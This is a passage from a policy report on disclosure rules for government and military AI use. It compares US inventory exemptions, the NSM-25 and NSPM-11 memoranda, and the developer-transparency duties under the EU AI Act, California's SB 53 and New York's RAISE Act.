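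In another way, excluding systems is worse for the public than excluding whole agencies. Anyone can see that the CIA has no inventory and ask Congress why, but a reader of the State Department's inventory cannot tell how many classified uses the department left out. The department also decides for itself which systems qualify, so it has some room to stretch the definition, which no official can do with the list of intelligence agencies.

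The Act tells OMB to require each agency head to keep an inventory of the agency's current and planned AI uses. It does not mention national security systems, and its qualifications about national security and other protected information concern only how agencies share the inventory with each other and the public. On a plain reading, the State Department should therefore list the AI on its classified networks and withhold those entries from publication, but OMB's guidance lets it omit them from the inventory.

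OMB could probably correct this without new legislation by requiring civilian agencies to keep a classified annex. The public would see little of it at first, but inspectors and congressional committees could examine it. However, Congress required inventories for only five years, so the legal duty expires in early 2028 unless renewed.

### The Pentagon's missing totals

In 2024 OMB tried to give the public a rough idea of how much AI the Pentagon uses. Its memo M-24-10 required agencies to report yearly totals for AI uses they did not list individually, including Defense Department uses. Agencies had to report how many of these uses affected rights or safety and whether they complied with the risk rules. OMB added this requirement after receiving public comments, according to FedScoop's *White House hopeful ‘more maturity’ of data collection will improve AI inventories*.

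The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) gives no totals. It notes the department's exemption from the inventory and reports no waivers to disclose. It also describes an internal inventory in progress, starting with an initial list of uses, and an effort to bring approved medical devices into line with the rules. The department clearly has some AI that is not a national security system, and it was already recording such uses by then.

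Publishing totals was mandatory for only one round of reporting, because M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, contains no equivalent requirement. OMB's 2025 guidance exempted the Pentagon from both the individual entries and the list of common commercial uses. Nothing in M-25-21 requires the department to report a collective figure, although a note at the end could be read as implying this because it exempts the Pentagon from inventorying "individual use cases". That phrase is probably left over from M-24-10, where it made sense.

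A much smaller duty to publish numbers remains. When an agency waives a risk rule for a use it withholds from its public inventory, it must still publish how many such uses there are and how many requirements it waived for each. The Pentagon has to report waivers, so it can reasonably be expected to publish these numbers for its unlisted uses too. They would not show how much AI the department uses overall, and the count would be zero if it granted no waivers.

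Even the original totals would have left out the most sensitive AI, because they covered only uses within the scope of M-24-10, which excluded national security systems. They would still have given the public a yearly measure of the Pentagon's more ordinary AI. Restoring the totals would take little work if the department has kept up its internal list, and a single total would reveal little about any particular use.

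### The inventory's size and its gaps

The inventory has grown quickly. FedScoop reports that agencies first listed about 1,700 uses for 2024, more than double the number for 2023. The 2024 list later grew to 2,133, partly because several agencies had missed the deadline. The 2025 total was about 3,600, based on the 105 percent increase reported by Government Executive (2026).

That percentage exaggerates the growth because it compares the 2025 total with an early 2024 count of 1,757. The increase from the later 2024 count was about 69 percent. The number of entries is also a crude measure of how much AI the government uses, since a small trial and a tool for a whole department can each count as one entry.

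Civilian agencies that run large public services have the most entries. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services listed 271 uses and the Department of Veterans Affairs 229. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, they were the only two of 37 agencies with more than 200. Health and Human Services led again in 2025, with 447 active uses. These rankings depend on which agencies have to report as well as on how much AI they use. The Pentagon might well be near the top if it published an inventory.

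The same exemption has limited audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. GAO selected 12 agencies for a review of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but could use the inventories of only 11 because the exemption covers the twelfth, the Defense Department. GAO could still ask the department about the challenges it faced, but had no inventory to compare with the others. GAO also left the department out of a separate review of whether inventories were complete and accurate, but that was because GAO had recently published other reports on the department's AI.

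Entries can also disappear without explanation. FedScoop noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that can recognise objects and faces in images, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's list for 2024. If the FBI had stopped using Rekognition, the entry should have remained, because the 2024 rules required agencies to keep retired uses on the list and mark them as no longer in use.

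The FBI may have decided that the use no longer met the criteria, perhaps because it had become part of a national security system. The Justice Department may have withheld the entry to protect an investigation method, or listed the same work under another name. It may have made a mistake, since FedScoop describes the early inventories as full of errors and inconsistencies. The public cannot tell from the two lists alone which of these happened, and only some of them would involve a national-security exemption.

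Entries that disappear from later inventories may be even harder to investigate. Under the 2025 rules, agencies have to report a retired use in only one more inventory and can then drop it. A researcher who finds an entry missing will have to check the previous year's list to learn whether the agency retired the tool or removed the entry for another reason.

### One model in four places

If four government offices use the same commercial language model, whether each must list it in the inventory depends almost entirely on the office and the computer system rather than the model.

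Pentagon employees ask the model about leave, pensions and moving allowances on an unclassified network. This is routine personnel work, so the system is probably not a national security system and M-25-21 applies to it. But the Pentagon does not have to list the use, because the whole department is exempt from the inventory. The same is true of the Pentagon platform for which OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT. If the department began using the model to help decide promotions, the use would probably be high-impact, and the department would have to publish a summary of any waiver from the risk rules.

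An intelligence agency that uses the model to analyse satellite images of foreign air bases does not have to list the use either. It is exempt because it belongs to the intelligence community and because its system involves intelligence activities. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which does much of this work, is also exempt as part of the Defense Department. Congress could repeal any one of these exemptions without making the agency list the model. If it repealed all three, the agency could still withhold the entry from the public because the work is classified.

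The FBI's search tool is the hardest case. If agents use it on an unclassified network to search files on bank fraud, the Justice Department must report that use to OMB. The use is high-impact if the tool's results are a principal basis for identifying suspects. The department could remove details that would expose an investigation method, but it should publish the rest of the entry. If only the FBI's intelligence branch uses the tool, or if the tool runs on a classified network, the department does not have to report it.

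Suppose fraud investigators and counter-intelligence officers share one unclassified search system, the kind of mixed system commenters asked OMB about in 2024. The FBI could argue that the whole system involves intelligence activities, so the model is a component of a national security system regardless of who is using it. But OMB excludes AI only "when it is being used" as such a component, and its rules apply to the AI function rather than to the whole information system. A fraud search could therefore count as a separate use that the department has to report. The second reading fits the purpose of the inventory better, but the FBI has a respectable case for the first under the statutory definition. OMB could settle the question with a sentence in next year's guidance.

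At the State Department, diplomats use the model on a classified network to draft cables. State is a civilian department and has to publish an inventory, but its classified network is a national security system because officials always protect it under the rules for classified information. The department therefore does not have to list this use, even if diplomats only ask the model to correct their grammar. If the department also offers the model on its unclassified network, it must disclose that use. If staff there use the model only for drafting, the department can certify that they use commercial AI to write documents. The public inventory would then show that the department drafts documents with AI, but it would not name the model or reveal that diplomats also use it for classified cables.

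## The separate US rules for exempt systems

President Biden issued the separate rules for national security systems in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, set the policy and assigned tasks to agencies. Most of the detailed rules were in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), published the same day. Every federal use of AI was to come under either OMB's rules or this framework, so systems exempt from the public inventory were still subject to separate rules.

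President Trump rescinded the 2024 rules on 5 June 2026 and ordered new ones. Six months later, the public can read his order but apparently none of the main documents it called for.

### Banned and high-impact uses

The framework banned nine uses of AI. Agencies could not track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, infer anyone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also had to keep a human involved in every action critical to a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

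Some of the bans were narrower than they sound. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an air strike if it had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. It could circulate intelligence analysis that relied entirely on AI if it warned readers of this. Other bans, such as the one on unlawfully suppressing free speech, mostly repeated existing law.

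The framework allowed a larger group of uses but classed them as high-impact, much as OMB's current civilian rules do, except that it also covered risks to national security. These uses included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and designing nuclear, chemical or biological materials that could become weapons. They also included malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, if the result might spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure. An NSA hacking tool built on a frontier model might have met that description.

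Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to:

- write an assessment of the expected benefits and the risks
- check that the data suited the task
- test the system in realistic conditions
- train the operators and arrange human oversight

The agency then had to keep monitoring the system, and it was not supposed to use the AI if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. As an internal check, someone not directly involved in developing the system also had to evaluate it where practicable, but that person could be the agency's own chief AI officer.

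Agencies had to tell employees and job applicants, as far as law and policy allowed, when AI contributed to an adverse decision about their employment or access to classified information. No equivalent requirement applied to travellers whom the same agencies labelled suspected terrorists.

### Who received the reports

If an intelligence agency used a language model to help decide which travellers were suspected terrorists, it had to list that use in a yearly inventory of high-impact AI, along with its purpose, benefits and risks. The agency had to send the inventory to the President's national security adviser. The framework did not require agencies to publish the inventory or name the underlying model.

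If realistic testing would have delayed urgent work, the agency's chief AI officer could waive it for up to a year and then renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that the test would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, gravely damage national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The head of the department and the national security adviser had to receive the details within three days. Each year the Defense Department, the intelligence community and other departments were to tell the public only how many waivers they had granted and how many were still active.

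Privacy and civil liberties officers had to describe every waiver, and the reasons for it, in the reports that a 2007 law requires them to send to congressional committees and agency heads. They also had to report at least yearly on their oversight of AI, and to make that report public as far as secrecy allowed. But neither NSM-25 nor the framework required agencies to give Congress the inventory.

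Most other reporting stayed inside the executive branch. For at least five years, the main departments were to report to the President each year on everything they had done under NSM-25 and its classified annex. Each department also had to issue guidance on AI in national security systems and publish it where feasible. Departments had to publish any categories they added to the lists of banned and high-impact uses, although they could put some in a classified annex.

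The public could therefore learn the rules and roughly how often agencies waived them, but not which systems agencies were using. The waiver totals would still have been useful, because a jump from three to sixty would have given reporters and legislators a reason to ask questions without revealing any intelligence methods.

### Civilian and classified testing

NSM-25 also divided the government's testing of frontier models. The AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, was the main contact for companies that volunteered their models. It led unclassified tests of models before their release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own.

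The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department was responsible for nuclear and radiological risks, which it could test using secret weapons data. The department had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving the model. Other agencies were to plan classified tests for biological and chemical threats.

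All these agencies had to send their results to the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. This would have given one civilian body an overview of most government testing, even where it could not see every detail.

Unclassified tests did not necessarily produce public results. The institute was to test at least two models within 180 days, if companies cooperated, and share its findings with the developers, the national security adviser and other agencies. It also had to send the President a yearly summary. NSM-25 required it to issue guidance on how developers should measure dangerous abilities, but did not require it to publish its findings on any particular model.

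The institute was also not responsible for evaluating models that agencies wanted to use for national security. An agency considering a model for intelligence work had to evaluate it itself under the framework, so even under the Biden rules, no civilian body was assigned to test the NSA's own AI tools.

### What Trump's memorandum changed

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11, rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the framework, which existed to carry out NSM-25. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers guidance that individual departments had issued. Trump separately told departments to update their policies once the new government-wide guidance was out, which suggests he expected their existing policies to remain until then.

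The memorandum has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies are to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national-security staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should use commercial or open-source technology from varied suppliers, and customise models or build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it.
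- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

The pillars contain no list of high-impact uses and no minimum set of tests. Trump left such details to a policy on AI in national security systems, which OMB was to write within 90 days with the Committee on National Security Systems, the body that sets security rules for these computers. The policy must include "reporting requirements", but the memorandum does not specify what agencies must report or to whom. The policy should also be consistent, as far as appropriate, with M-25-21, OMB's current rules for other government AI. It could therefore require an inventory like the civilian one, bring back the closed inventory of 2024, or require only occasional updates to the White House.

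A week later Trump issued a second memorandum, which suggests how such reporting might work. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), or NSPM-12, requires each agency to keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems and make it available to the director of the NSA. The inventory must include at least the number of systems that qualify and the number that do not. NSPM-12 also sets up a working group to determine which civilian agencies' systems qualify. This could stop an agency from stretching the definition to avoid listing its AI, but the inventory covers computer systems in general and need not identify the AI in them.

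NSPM-12 also orders new standards for reporting incidents on these systems. Agencies had until about 9 December 2026 to adopt them if each body used all the time allowed. The reports go to the NSA's director or to senior technology officials, not to the public. They mainly cover cybersecurity, so an AI model that gives analysts bad answers may not trigger one. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to include technical malfunctions, but doesn't use the term in its instructions. The definition may be left over from a deleted clause, or the classified annex may use the term.

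NSM-25 also had a non-public annex, so this kind of secrecy is not new. Readers of the public text cannot tell whether either annex only adds sensitive details or changes how the published rules work.

### Vendors and test methods

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This goes further than requiring a promise not to interfere, because it restricts what a company is able to do. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet on the memorandum, describes the rule more loosely, with all such interference forbidden "without prior approval", which would let the government agree to a shutdown.

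The rule has an obvious military purpose, since an army would not want a supplier to switch off its software during a war. It could also make public test reports less informative. For example, a developer might discover that its model gives dangerous advice, fix the fault and publish new test results. If the fix is a material change, the government's copy may keep the fault until an agency approves the update. Readers of the new report would not know which version the agency was running.

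Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year, such as for testing or urgent operations, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links these provisions to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and gives the NSA's use of Mythos as a likely reason for the waivers. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the number of waivers, so the public may not learn which companies have been excluded or granted waivers.

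Many of the new rules may end up in contracts. If they appear only there, they could be just as strict but much harder to find. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements for AI suppliers. Anyone could read the 2024 framework, but The Intercept had to sue to get even a redacted version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

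The memorandum does allow some publication. By October, the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. White House officials would review these before publication "where appropriate". Published methods would let outside experts judge whether the government was testing for the right things, but not how any model performed. There may be good reason to keep parts of the methods secret, since a developer who had seen a test could train a model to pass it.

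### The documents due by October

Four documents were due by 3 September 2026: the policy on AI in national security systems, the classified annex, a plan for computing resources, and a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Work due by 3 October included the test methods, a joint strategy on AI risk, new purchasing procedures, and a training curriculum.

None of these documents appears to have become public by early December. This is fairly certain for the weapons directive, because reporters, senators and researchers were all waiting for it. It is less certain for the others, which attracted much less attention, since an agency could post an unclassified policy on its website without making the news. Agencies may still have met their deadlines, because the annex is meant to be secret and the strategy and test methods only had to reach White House officials by October.

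The Department of Defense's current weapons directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The 2024 framework left such weapons to this directive and so did not include them in its list of high-impact uses. The department cleared the 2023 version for public release and announced it in a press statement. If the department has finished the new version, keeping it unpublished would break with that practice.

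Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a target of October 2027 for a new command to begin operating. The public can therefore follow the plans for the command in some detail, but cannot tell whether the rules for its weapons have changed.

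The public has always known more about the directive's rules than about their use. The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson's March 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed such a review. The department disclosed less after the 2023 update, as the article's headline indicates.

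Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump ordered the revision. He asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). He posed six questions, including how the directive would prevent friendly fire, and set a deadline of 26 June for answers (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He published the questions, but the department can answer them in private.

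The revision also matters because there may be a gap between the two sets of rules. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If such software does not count as one, the directive may not cover it. The framework, which is no longer in force, would have covered at least some of this software, for example through its ban on untested casualty estimates.

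### The two memoranda compared

The table shows what each set of rules requires or required, which may differ from what agencies actually published.

| Duty | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned uses | Nine specific bans | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance | Both sets of bans |
| Safeguards for high-impact uses | List of uses and minimum practices | General duty to test; details left to the new policy | The 2024 rules, but no new policy so far |
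| Inventory of AI uses | Yearly, to the national security adviser | Unspecified "reporting requirements" | 2024: no entries. 2026: undecided |
| Waivers | From safeguards, reported within three days | From contract termination, reported within 30 days | 2024: yearly totals. 2026: nothing required |
| Report on AI oversight | At least yearly, by privacy officers | None specified | 2024: as much as secrecy allowed. 2026: nothing required |
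| Departments' own guidance | Due within 180 days, then yearly review | Updates after the new policy, then yearly review | 2024: where feasible. 2026: nothing required |
| Test methods | Guidance for developers | Standard methods for national-security AI | 2024: the guidance. 2026: "where appropriate" |
| Test results | To the President, developers and other agencies | No reporting duty | No duty to publish under either |
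| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Revision within 90 days, then yearly review | The 2023 directive |

The biggest losses to public visibility are the waiver totals and the privacy officers' reports on AI. Those officers still have to report to Congress under the 2007 law, but NSPM-11 does not require them to cover AI specifically. Losing the inventory matters more for oversight behind closed doors, because the public was never going to see it. The new policy on national security systems could restore all three, and if the government publishes that policy, outsiders will know whether it does.

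### Whether the old rules slowed adoption

In its fact sheet on NSPM-11, the White House calls NSM-25 outdated and argues that it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports a growing view inside the White House that security agencies are adopting frontier models too slowly while the technology and foreign rivals advance.

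The framework plausibly caused delays, because an agency had to assess, test and document each high-impact use, and a new model might come out before it had finished. But the fact sheet gives no example of a useful system that the rules delayed. It also mentions the Pentagon's agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on classified networks, announced in May 2026 while NSM-25 was still in force. As for dependence on single vendors, NSM-25 had called for officials to make it easier for inexperienced companies to compete for contracts.

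The argument from speed is also much stronger against some duties than others. Realistic testing and the search for an independent evaluator can delay a deployment, but publishing the number of waivers once a year does not. The administration could have relaxed the safeguards and kept the public totals, which would have shown how often agencies needed the extra freedom.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, criticises NSPM-11 mainly because Trump removed the framework's bans, high-impact list and minimum practices without a comparable replacement (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to many noncitizens in the United States. EPIC wrote this four days after the signing,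 when the new policy was still three months away. That policy may fill some of these gaps, but Trump did not require it to contain any particular ban or safeguard.

Other analysts see less of a break. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" once the White House's rhetoric is set aside. Both presidents wanted faster adoption of AI and held human commanders responsible for it. He adds that an update to the weapons directive was already expected and could make the text easier for the public to understand. But he doubts that the administration's critics will trust it to enforce its own rules.

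Horowitz is right that the broad aims have stayed much the same, but the reporting duties have changed far more. A promise that commanders will be accountable does not let an outsider check whether they are. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in the Small Wars Journal, describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, which fits the loss of reporting duties better than Horowitz's account of continuity does.

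Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees a change in who tests AI models. The Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, while NSPM-11 has the security agencies build their own test methods and facilities. The contrast is real but incomplete, because NSM-25 had already given classified testing to the NSA and the Energy Department. NSPM-11 gives the civilian institute no role and omits its right to receive the other agencies' results.

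Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads NSPM-11 as a turn towards caution, citing its demand for rigorous testing and its ban on unlawful surveillance. This reading makes sense compared with Trump's 2025 statements, in which he treated most AI rules as obstacles. But the new memorandum is less specific than the 2024 framework about both testing and surveillance.

Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law, including the revised rules on autonomous weapons. A president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum in one sentence, as Trump did with NSM-25, but cannot cancel a statute that way. Congress has already taken a small step with the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which provides for notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09. That duty survived the change of memorandum, but it does not guarantee the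 public any information. It also depends on the directive, so if the Pentagon's revision requires fewer reviews, there will be fewer waivers to report.

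## What model developers must publish and what they may withhold

A company that trains a frontier model can have a duty to report on it even when the army or intelligence service using the model has none. Exemptions such as Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act depend on what a system is for, and the gaps in the US inventory depend on which agency or network runs it. The developer's duties begin earlier, when it trains a large model or first supplies it to a customer, and they continue even if one of the customers is an intelligence service. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, California law required it to publish summaries of its risk assessments, regardless of the NSA's use of Mythos 5.

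The duty to publish is weaker when a developer alters a model for the state or builds one only for the state. Developers also give much of the information to regulators in confidence.

### EU duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them since August 2026. Article 53 requires a company that sells such a model in the EU to write technical documentation, give a shorter set of documents to firms that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer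 must test such a model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Companies may decline to sign, as Meta did, but must then show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. The table lists what a signatory must produce for a frontier model. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

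| Document | Source of the duty | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of training data | Article 53 | Anyone |
| Technical documentation, with test results | Article 53 | The AI Office and national regulators, on request |
| Documents for firms that build on the model | Article 53 | Those firms, and the AI Office on request |
| Safety framework and model report | Code of Practice | The AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary |
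| Serious-incident reports | Article 55 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |

The training summary is the only document that developers must publish unconditionally, and it contains little information about a model's dangers. It describes data sources, such as large public datasets and the websites the developer copied from most. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so the public should at least learn that each one exists.

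The AI Office can see far more than the public. The technical documentation covers the company's tests of the model, their results and how the company distributes it, which could reveal a separate channel for government customers. The model report explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets. A company that thinks publication is unnecessary can therefore comply without publishing any summaries, unless the AI Office disagrees.

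The Code addresses national security in one provision, which lets signatories redact the model reports they give the AI Office only where national-security laws that apply to them require it. An American developer could therefore withhold classified test results from the AI Office as well as from the public. Citizens can request the Commission's documents under the EU's access-to-documents law, but a full model report would probably fall under at least one of that law's exceptions for defence, public security and commercial interests.

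### Whether the military exclusion covers models

Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems" but does not mention models, so it is unclear whether the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to a company that sells a general-purpose model only to defence ministries.

Read literally, the national-security exemption in Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems but not the models inside them. Recital 97 explains that models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. Article 2's exemptions for scientific research and for testing before a product goes on sale both cover "AI systems or AI models", and judges usually assume that such differences in wording are deliberate. A defence ministry's targeting system would then be exempt, but the company that supplied the model inside it would still have to document the model and report to the AI Office.

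A ministry or its supplier would argue that the exclusion also covers a model that serves only exempt systems. The governments drafted the exclusion before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models, so the omission of models could be an oversight. It also seems odd to regulate one part of a weapon but not the weapon itself. And the opening rule of Article 2(3), which preserves the member states' powers over national security, applies to the whole Act, not only to systems.

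The literal reading is probably the better one. The negotiators added models to the research exemption, a few lines away, but not to this one, which is hard to explain as an oversight. It is also reasonable to regulate the component, because the duties on general-purpose models exist to track what a model can do before anyone has decided how to use it. The argument from state powers is a stronger objection, but it fits a ministry's own model better than a commercial product.

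The European Commission has not settled whether the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when all of a model's customers are armies. Its July 2025 guidelines explain which models and companies the rules cover, but they don't address this case. Its earlier guidelines on the Act's bans discuss the national-security exclusion as it applies to AI systems, and legal scholars have also concentrated on systems.

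Even if the Court of Justice adopted the literal reading, a government could still protect its secrets under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets member states withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. The article protects states rather than companies, but a defence ministry could invoke it if the AI Office asked how a model had performed on classified data. The literal reading would give the AI Office much more information than the public, which would get a training summary and perhaps an entry in the Commission's list.

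### California's Senate Bill 53

California's law gives the public more information than the EU's does, but gives regulators less. It took effect on 1 January 2026, a little over a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must publish a transparency report for each new model and a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, when they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased weights. Under the EU Code, by contrast, publication depends on whether the company thinks it necessary. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

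The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists "the national security of the United States" among the grounds for redaction. A developer may also redact to comply with federal or state law, including laws that protect classified information. It must explain what it removed, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A developer that removed the results of a test of its model's nuclear-weapons knowledge might therefore say that it withheld results of a sensitive test, or only that it removed something for security reasons.

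The developer "shall retain the unredacted information for five years", but no official has a routine right to read it. The attorney general could presumably obtain it in an investigation or a lawsuit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law contains "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This objection is especially strong for redactions, because a journalist cannot easily tell whether the developer needed to withhold the information or just found it convenient.

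*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, is more favourable. It describes the law as a way to collect evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules, with companies disclosing what they know and the state checking it. But it also says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, which concedes part of the critics' point.

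A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months. These summaries, like incident reports and whistleblower reports, are "exempt from the California Public Records Act". The legislature said that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption applies whether or not a report concerns national security, so it also covers reports of commercial accidents. Officials may share incident reports with the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" risks to national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

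### Federal activity and federal contracts

According to a California State Assembly analysis, the exclusion of "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk was one of several that legislators added to the bill by amendment.

The wording excludes lawful federal activity, not the models used in it. A company that sells a model to the Pentagon must still assess whether criminals could use it to build a biological weapon. The company should arguably also consider whether foreign spies could steal the Pentagon's copy, since the theft would not be lawful federal activity. But it can leave out the risk that a lawful federal cyber operation damages more than its target.

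This exclusion applies to only part of the definition of a critical safety incident. There is no exception for federal users when loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury. If operators lost control of a model on a military network and someone was hurt, the developer would have to report it within 15 days of finding out. But the developer might never find out, because the military has no duty to tell it. If the facts were classified, the developer could not lawfully send them to a state emergency office.

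A less-noticed clause near the end of the statute could matter more. Under it, the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency can therefore override part of a state disclosure law by writing a secrecy term into a contract. Many defence contracts already bar suppliers from releasing even unclassified information about the work without an official's approval. The word "strictly" suggests that a developer must still publish if it can do so without breaking the contract, for instance by asking for that approval. If the official refuses, the developer does not have to publish.

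A developer that relies on a contract to avoid publishing information does not have to say so, because the duty to publish no longer applies. Unlike a redaction, the omission is therefore not visible to the public.

The statute also treats testing differently from use. A company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for development or evaluation. If Anthropic gives an unreleased model to the NSA for testing, it does not have to publish anything. If the NSA then starts using the model for its own work, Anthropic has deployed it and must publish a transparency report, unless a contract prevents this.

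### New York's RAISE Act

According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state had opened registration for large developers by mid-November and that the attorney general had set up a team to enforce the law.

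The amendment removed the provisions that would have done most to check redactions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the Act as first signed. The public would have seen redacted safety protocols, but developers would have had to make the unredacted versions available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed the protocols, and to publish a summary of the audit with appropriate redactions.

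The replacement text (New York State Senate, 2026) contains neither duty. Its redaction clause matches California's almost word for word, including the national-security ground, the required explanation and the five-year storage period. The text also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that a published system card can satisfy the transparency-report requirement, as it can in California.

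Some differences remain. New York developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has happened. The state will publish a list of registered large developers. New York's law also has no clause that puts federal contracts ahead of its own requirements. A developer whose contract forbids publication would have to make a case for withholding information, either by redacting it for national security or by arguing in court that federal law overrides the state's.

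A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and may consider requiring developers to publish more, including information after an incident. It could also require developers to send it their frameworks. Requiring unredacted versions would restore part of what the amendment removed, though a company might dispute the office's authority to make such a rule.

Incident reports will be "exempt from disclosure" under the state's public-records law. The exemption is also meant to cover companies' summaries of the risks of using their models internally, but it refers to section 1421 of the AI law, and section 1422 is the one that requires companies to send those summaries. The drafters seem to have copied California's arrangement without checking the section number. A newspaper could use this to argue that the summaries are public, but it would probably lose because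 the AI law also requires the office to accept them confidentially and restrict who sees them.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share the reports securely with other states. That would inform officials in those states but not the public, because the RAISE Act keeps a report exempt from disclosure after the office shares it.

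### Later laws and federal pre-emption

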